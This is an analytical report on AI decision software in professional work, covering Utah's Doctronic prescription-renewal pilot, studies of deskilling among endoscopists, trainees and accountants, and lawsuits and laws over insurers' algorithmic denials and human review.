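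The agreement also lists measures of performance, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, sets two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### What the first five months showed

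In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. News reports say that doctors agreed with either 91% or 97% of its renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that both figures are correct. The first doctor to review a renewal agreed in 91% of cases and asked for more information in the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the rest, and in 97% of all renewals at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate.

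Given 250 requests, the software would have recommended 180 renewals and referred the other 70 cases. The first doctor would have agreed with about 164 of the renewals, and the second would have accepted about 11 of the remaining 16, leaving five that neither approved. Doctors would have considered 48 of the referrals appropriate and 22 overcautious.

The 91% is the better measure. The second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so her review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If she had also checked a sample of the renewals the first doctor approved, she might have questioned some of them.

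Both doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals from information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might not have known anything was missing. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. This may mean that the software is about as good as a doctor, or that doctors are inconsistent about renewals, like the specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions.

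There is little evidence yet on patient outcomes. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated drug for years.

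The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, when a doctor no longer reviews each renewal in advance.

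A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider, and without Doctronic some of them may run out of pills.

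The same memorandum concedes that these comparisons have limits. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not his kidney function or blood pressure, or whether a specialist recently told him to stop taking one of those drugs. These gaps matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The office relied partly on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself considers kidney tests relevant.

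The office decided not to require access to the patient's full record for renewal. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share it or have a free video appointment, and to note the reasons of any who declined. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a doctor regularly.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, raised another concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to get patients in for a check-up, and an automatic renewal removes that reason. Even a perfectly accurate system could leave some patients with worse care. Mello also criticised the lack of an independent evaluation, and the state has since begun one.

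### Insurance and the name on the prescription

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the software to the same standard as a physician. The agreement with Utah doesn't require this. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited any claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals. Courts have not settled who is liable for errors by such software, as Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

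A prescription can also carry the name of a doctor who never saw it. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being named as the prescriber of a renewal that the software authorised, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a pharmacist could receive a prescription that looks much like any other, except for a label identifying it as AI-generated.

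### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic has moved more slowly than one might expect from the numbers in its agreement. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Origo, reported in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot had not left phase 1. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state has kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list.

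Utah has gone further with other companies. Nolla Health's software, which launched on 5 October, examines photographs of a patient's face and writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions before they are issued for only the first 100 patients, and afterwards for the next 400. The drugs are less risky than Doctronic's, but choosing a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one. This time the company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

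### What evidence did each step require?

| Step | Main evidence beforehand | What nobody had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Computer marks on mammograms | The software marked cancers that radiologists had missed | That radiologists found more cancers with it in practice |
| AI in place of a second reader | Varied; Copenhagen switched before MASAI reported | That as few women would die of breast cancer |
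| Retinal screening | A trial with pass marks set in advance | That fewer patients would lose their sight |
| Insulin dosing | Similarity to a device already on sale, the usual basis for FDA clearance | That patients would have fewer complications of diabetes |
| Prescription renewal | A company study of 500 urgent-care cases | That renewals were as safe as a doctor's |

Software that received more authority did not face stricter demands. Retinal screening, which can only refer patients or ask them to come back, had to pass the clearest test. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was that its treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of urgent-care cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-standing drug has become dangerous. Doctronic's software would also have failed the test that Utah later set for Legion, which required more than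 98%, because it reached only 91% and 97%.

Demanding proof of longer lives before every step would be unreasonable, because such trials can take decades and patients may lose out while they wait. MASAI's count of interval cancers was a sensible compromise, since it took two years and measured something that matters to patients. A similar trial of renewals could assign patients at random to Doctronic or their usual clinic, then count how many ran out of medicine, missed a blood test or ended up in hospital. Utah could start one while a doctor still checks every renewal, but it would have to continue into phase 2 to show what happens when the doctor stops checking every one.

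## Do professionals lose skill when they rely on a system?

A doctor who checks a system's output has to know what a good decision looks like, and she may lose that knowledge if the system makes all the decisions. Suppose software sets every dose of gentamicin on a ward. A doctor who used to work out the doses herself may forget how. Losing a skill by relying on a system is called deskilling. A trainee who arrives after the software may never learn to work out the doses, which is called never-skilling. Either may also pick up the system's mistakes. If the software regularly sets the dose too high for very thin patients, a doctor may come to regard those doses as normal and prescribe them herself when the software is down.

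To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure the same people's unaided work before and after a period of using the system. They also need a comparison group that never had the system, because unaided performance can change for other reasons. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure, so a study of never-skilling should randomly assign them to learn with or without the system and then test everyone without it. To find out whether people have learned a system's mistakes, researchers must know where the system goes wrong and look for the same errors in unaided work. An overall accuracy score could hide these errors, since a trainee might improve in general while copying one of them.

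Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute ran experiments of this last kind in 2023. Participants classified images of tissue for an invented disease, with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of image. People who had worked with the system kept making its mistake after it was removed. The participants were not clinicians and knew nothing about the disease beforehand, so an experienced pathologist might be harder to mislead.

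### Doctors who improved with the Leeds program

The oldest medical evidence suggests that a system can improve the skill of the people who use it. In 1974 Tim de Dombal's team reported on 552 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The clinicians' own performance improved during the trial of the team's diagnostic program, and the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended, the figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

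Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested a simpler version with staff who had never used the system. Over the first five months, the accuracy of the doctors' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%. When the computer's feedback stopped, their accuracy fell back.

Doctors can learn from this kind of feedback because they see their mistakes while they still remember the patient. A doctor using the program had to ask a standard set of questions, examine the patient and make her own diagnosis. She could then compare it with the program's diagnosis and, some days later, with the final one. Suppose she had diagnosed appendicitis in 30 patients and only 20 had it. She might never hear about the other ten without records, especially if a different team treated them. If she had the records, she could look for what those ten had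 in common, such as pain that had never moved to the lower right of the abdomen.

The fall in accuracy afterwards suggests that much of the improvement did not come from lasting knowledge. Doctors may have taken more care because they knew a computer would compare its answer with theirs, or the form may have reminded them what to ask. Junior doctors also change posts often, so some of those working after the feedback stopped may have had little time to learn from it.

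*Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital* (McAdam, Brock and colleagues, 1990) describes a hospital that kept the program. Junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10% to 15% in the first few years and stayed at the higher level for the next decade, although the staff changed, so newcomers evidently reached the same standard as their predecessors. Because the program was still in use, the study can't show how well any of them would have managed without it.

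In their trial at eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues considered the danger that doctors would "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to make decisions. They saw no sign of this. The few doctors who disliked the system ignored it, and the rest appeared to use it responsibly. This was only an impression, because the researchers did not withdraw the program and retest the doctors.

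A later study, De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam's *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (1991), compared three kinds of support for inexperienced doctors at two hospitals, with 12,506 patients. Doctors who used structured forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well as those who used the forms and received the computer's advice on each patient. So a hospital might get much of the benefit by using the software for training and letting doctors decide without its advice.

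### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

Doctors using the Leeds program made their own diagnosis, but some newer software gives its answer before the doctor has one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. If the box appears before the doctor notices the polyp, she doesn't find out whether she would have seen it herself.

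Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers, so a real fall of six percentage points would matter to patients.

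The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, and the clinics' work changed at about the time they began using it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

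The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the software, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though chance could explain the difference. They may have come to depend on the software so much that its help only partly made up for their loss of skill. But a heavier caseload could produce the same figures if it lowered detection both with and without the software, and the software recovered some of the loss.

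The decline was also uneven. At the clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. When a group's initial rate is unusually high partly by luck, it will tend to fall even if nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the large drops at the better clinics.

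Three months is also a short time in which to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the software became less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If this is what happened, the doctors could still have found the adenomas by looking harder, and "deskilling" is a slightly misleading name for the effect. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but a lapse of attention may be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

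### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

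| | Poland | Norway, inexperienced | Norway, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success means finding | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |
| When the later test took place | On AI-free days during the same months | After the clinics had removed the AI | After the clinics had removed the AI |

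The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but neither group's unaided performance changed significantly afterwards. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% came mostly from a change in how the examinations were divided among the doctors, rather than from learning. Three of the doctors who had found the fewest polyps did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. If all seven had repeated their own earlier rates, the group would still have reached about 36%.

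The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The plausible range for the Polish fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so a true fall of three points would fit both studies.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. A doctor who knows that the software will be back tomorrow may stay in the habit of waiting for its help. Once she no longer has it, she has to search properly again, and any loss of skill may disappear over the next few weeks.

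The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the software less, which would make them less likely to lose skill. The software did not help them find more polyps, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian study also differed in not counting polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so their apparent losses may have been mainly among smaller growths, some of which the Norwegian study would not have counted.

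The Norwegian study had no comparison group either, and it lasted from 2021 to 2025. Inexperienced doctors might have improved during that time even without the software, which could have hidden a loss of skill from relying on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so this is less of a concern for doctors who had already done that many. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then compare their unaided results immediately afterwards and again some months later.

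### Learning a task with AI

Most of the randomised evidence on never-skilling, where people fail to learn a skill because they rely on a system, comes from outside medicine. In a 2026 trial for Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

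The developers who had the assistant write or repair their code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts or code scored 65% or more. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the developers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and might have done well without AI. Having the assistant reduced learning on average in the trial, but the trial did not test whether telling people to ask for explanations would prevent this.

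A trial with students found the opposite average effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant during a study session. A session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and having AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. Part of the benefit remained a week later. However, participants who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores.

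The aims of the two tasks may explain some of the difference. Shen and Tamkin's developers had to produce working code, which the assistant could do for them, while Contractor and Reyes's participants were there to study. Even in Contractor and Reyes's study, participants who used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it, and the benefit was concentrated among those who asked for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a group of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but made later unaided work worse, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

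A supervisor who sees only the assisted work may not notice a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Their results with AI were better than what they could do without it. People chose whether to ask, so some of the gap may be because weaker solvers wanted more help.

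Medicine still has little evidence of this kind. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Lau and colleagues measured how well trainee endoscopists detected polyps with the software, but not how well they could do so later without it. The closest evidence comes from the seven inexperienced doctors in Norway, who seem to have performed better while they had the software and then returned to their earlier level without it. All seven had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study provides little evidence about people who learn with the software from their first day.

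### Accountants without their software

A company may not notice that its staff have lost skill until it stops using the system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a firm that stopped using its software for fixed assets, which are long-lasting possessions such as vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over the years they are used. If a van costs €30,000 and should last five years, they normally charge €6,000 a year, so after three years its value in the accounts is €12,000. If the company then sells it for €15,000, they must record a gain of €3,000. Each step is easy, but a large company has thousands of assets and many exceptions.

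Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* describes a firm whose software did one task automatically and apparently well. When managers withdrew the software during a reorganisation, staff found they could not do the task without it, which caused serious problems for clients.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, traced the loss of skill to complacency among both the staff and the organisation. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its output less carefully and did less to maintain their own competence. These changes reinforce one another. An accountant who no longer understands the calculation can't check it properly, and if she finds no errors, she has even less reason to refresh her knowledge. Workers and managers may both fail to notice, because the reports keep arriving on time.

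This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody had tested its accountants before the software arrived. Some may have forgotten how to do the work, while others may have joined later and never learned it. A firm trying to restore the skill may need only a refresher for the first group, but it has to teach the second from the beginning, and the last colleague who could teach them may have retired.

### Who is most at risk?

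In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed a theory of technology dominance to predict when a decision aid will take over from its user. People with little experience of a task are likely to rely on the aid, especially if the task is complex. Experienced people rely on it when they know it well and its method is similar to their own, a similarity known as cognitive fit. Novices run the greater risk of a bad decision because they rely on advice they can't evaluate.

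The theory also predicts that professionals who keep using an aid will gradually lose the skills it replaces. If a whole profession depends on such aids, the theory predicts that its knowledge will grow more slowly, because fewer people will work through hard cases and discover something new.

The short-run predictions are easier to test, and many of the studies listed by TheorizeIt, an online catalogue of theories, concern how much people rely on an aid and how good their decisions are while they use it. For example, Williams analysed more than 4,900 transactions at one organisation for a dissertation and found that people relied less on the more complex aids. This finding is useful to designers but doesn't show whether anyone's skill changed.

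Auditing offers some evidence about long-term effects. Many large firms use software that takes auditors through a job in a fixed order. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) compare the result to an assembly line, and report that experienced auditors feel unable to concentrate on what they know to be important. They also cite research by Dowling, Leech and Moroney, who found that restrictive systems seemed to limit what accounting professionals learned early in their careers. This is never-skilling in an ordinary workplace, though firms with restrictive software may differ in other ways, such as hiring and training.

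The colonoscopy results only partly fit the theory. As it predicts, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors used the software's help more than the experienced ones. But the only apparent loss of skill was among Polish doctors with decades of practice. If that loss was real, experience did not protect them. Experts have more skill to lose, and they may find it harder to notice that they have stopped paying attention to a task they have done thousands of times.

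### Does a lost skill matter if the system is always there?

Professions often give up skills, and patients are probably no worse off now that few doctors work out gentamicin doses on paper. If the system is reliable and always available, professionals could spend the time they would have used to practise the old skill on something more useful. On this view, the accountants had trouble because the software was withdrawn without a plan.

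The argument is strong for a task the system does almost perfectly. It is weaker where the professional is supposed to catch the system's errors, because she needs the skill even on days when the system is running. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A skilled doctor corrects four of its errors and wrongly reverses one good answer, so together they are right in 93. After years of relying on it, she corrects two errors and reverses two good answers, which leaves them at 90. Her accuracy without the system has meanwhile dropped from 80% to 60%. If the system is down for 10 cases in every 1,000, the cost of her lost skill is:

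extra errors while the system is down = 10 × (80% − 60%) = 2

extra errors while it is running = 990 × (93% − 90%) ≈ 30

A better backup server would deal with only the first two. These figures are invented, and they assume that the doctor improved on the system to begin with. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made its predictions worse, so their employer would lose little if they lost their skill at predicting. Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends largely on whether the professional was improving on the system.

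Software such as the Leeds program also relies on doctors to examine the patient. A doctor who stops making diagnoses may become worse at noticing what a diagnosis depends on, and the software would then have a poorer record to work from. An employer that lets a skill lapse needs to be sure that nobody still uses it for another part of the job.

### Keeping skills up

Professionals can do some of their work unaided to keep their skills, but this may do little good if it exercises the part of the job that people don't forget. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The following year, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track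 of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

In the Polish study, endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, yet their unaided detection still appeared to fall. A heavier caseload may have caused the fall. If it didn't, frequent unaided work was not enough to maintain their skill, perhaps because nobody told them which adenomas they had missed.

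Measures that make people think before they accept advice, such as giving their own answer first, might also preserve skill. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have tested such measures mostly in single sessions. In one study, the measures reduced over-reliance most among people who already enjoy thinking hard. The measures also take time, so they are difficult to keep up in a workplace that rewards speed. People may learn to click through prompts to reflect, as they do with drug alerts. De Jong also raises the possibility that professionals will come to depend on the prompts and stop reflecting without them.

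Tests without AI can at least reveal a problem that assisted work hides. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that enforced no ban on AI. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers think contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that having to pass such a test changes how people practise.

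The Leeds studies suggest combining unaided work with feedback. An endoscopy clinic could switch off the boxes for some patients, record the doctor's search, and have the software review the recording before the examination ends. She would see which polyps she had missed and could still go back and remove them. The clinic would also have a record of her unaided detection rate. Researchers would still need to compare this approach with ordinary unaided days and keep measuring after the feedback stops, because the doctors in Leeds lost their gains when theirs stopped.

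## Does requiring human approval keep the decision with the professional?

Lawmakers who worry about software making decisions usually require human review, in which a person examines the system's output before or after it takes effect. The reviewer is meant to be a named person who can understand the output, question it and reverse it. But a doctor who never learned to work out a dose can still click "approve" on an output they don't understand, and an official with 40 cases to finish by the evening can approve one they have no time to question.

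American health insurers are a good test of rules that require human approval. They often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and they commonly promise in their contracts that a clinician will make that judgement. Patients have sued two of the largest insurers, claiming that software made the judgement instead.

### How many days in a nursing home?

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, an older patient may need a few weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan decides how long to keep paying for that care.

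nH Predict estimates how long such a patient will need. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought for roughly $2.5 billion. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurers, the program compares the patient with about six million earlier ones and produces a number of days. Suppose that similar patients stayed 17 days on average, but some left after 8 days and others after 40. Then 17 may be an excellent estimate for the group and a bad limit for a patient whose wound has become infected.

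The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days because of the program's estimate, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

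For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could let one person stay longer only by sending others home earlier. Either way, a target like this would make the estimate hard to ignore, even if a doctor signed every denial.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services division, said staff do not use the tool to make coverage determinations. The company says the tool helps families and facilities plan for the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

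No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed several of the claims in 2025 but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators who recommended how much care to cover. The company does not have to hand over the source code. The staff records may be more revealing than the code, because the same estimate could be harmless if staff are free to depart from it.

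### What the appeals show

The nH Predict complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Many people have quoted the 90% as the tool's error rate, but nobody reviewed the other 9,980 denials, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be far lower.

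Better evidence comes from the inspector general of the US health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers then reversed 95% of those:

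share of all denials reversed = 18% × 95% ≈ 17%

So at least one denial in six was overturned on review. NaviHealth, which handled half of all the requests, denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Some appeals may have succeeded because the doctor sent in missing documents. The figures also concern admission, whereas the lawsuit is about when to end a stay, so they are not evidence about nH Predict. They do suggest that the first round of checks let many mistakes through, whether people or software made them.

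The plaintiffs in the Minnesota case have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat it as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Besides compensation for denied care, the plaintiffs want compensation for overpayment. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their plans because UnitedHealth had replaced the review process they were paying for with nH Predict. On that theory, a member can lose money even if the software never gets her own case wrong.

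### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks bills for care that patients have already received to see whether Cigna covers the procedure for the diagnosis listed. According to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the system let Cigna's doctors deny mismatched claims in batches of hundreds or thousands.

The lawsuit followed a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If that is correct, all the reviews together took:

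300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

A single minute for each claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

Cigna calls the lawsuit a misunderstanding. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes the company as saying that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. Patients have already had the treatment, and most owe nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm", but a plain list of approved diagnoses can settle a decision just as completely as a machine-learned model.

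Cigna might also say that its doctors exercised their judgement when they drew up the list. If a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, opening 1,000 files to confirm this wastes doctors' time. But the list is checked only against the bill. If a patient had a second condition that justified the test and her doctor didn't enter it, only someone who opened her file would find it.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd decided which legal claims against Cigna could go ahead. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim. Cigna had argued that its process met the plans' requirement for a medical director to decide on medical necessity. Drozd replied that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with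 the plain language of the plan.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also considered a California law under which only a licensed physician, or another competent, licensed health professional, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The court reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

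Cigna won other parts of the ruling. It submitted evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this, and Drozd accepted it as fact. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News explains, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

Two named plaintiffs remained after another left the case in August 2026. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

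### California's SB 1120 and similar rules

California law therefore already required clinicians to make these denials, and the dispute was about whether signing them in batches met that requirement. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is more specific. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

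The law also restricts the software that insurers use to assist these decisions. The software must take the patient's own history and circumstances into account, and may not rely solely on group data. An estimate based only on how long similar patients stayed would not comply. Insurers must periodically review how well the software performs and let state regulators inspect it.

Inspecting a tool doesn't show what the doctor did with its output. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and does not require insurers to measure how often doctors catch a bad recommendation. A regulator could learn a good deal from computer logs, which may record whether the doctor opened the file before signing. It is easier to use logs to show that a review was fake than to show that it was real, because a doctor can open a file without reading it.

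Other states have passed similar laws. Texas has banned automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" since September 2025, and lets its insurance commissioner audit their use at any time. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Arizona's requirement comes closest to describing the mental work the reviewer must do, but is also the hardest to check from outside.

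Federal rules largely displace state laws for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected a patient in Gene Lokken's position, even in California. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but could not end coverage on that prediction alone and had to reassess the patient first. The agency later proposed further safeguards for AI but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

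In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, began an experiment in six states that uses technology companies to screen requests for certain services. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. A clinician who works for one of these companies has the authority to approve the care, but her employer gains if she refuses it.

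### Do warnings help?

Courts have tried to keep sentencing decisions with judges by warning them about risk-scoring software. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

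Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence, noting that he could check the answers and public records that went into the program, even if he couldn't see how it weighed them. It ruled that judges could consider such scores but could not use them to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long, and that they had to give independent reasons for the sentence.

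The court also required every report containing the scores to include written warnings to the judge that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups rather than individuals. Judges also had to be warned that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may treat minority offenders unfairly, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but no one, including him, could check. A judge who sees "high risk" and then looks for independent reasons will usually find some in the file, and can't easily tell whether she would have given them the same weight without the score.

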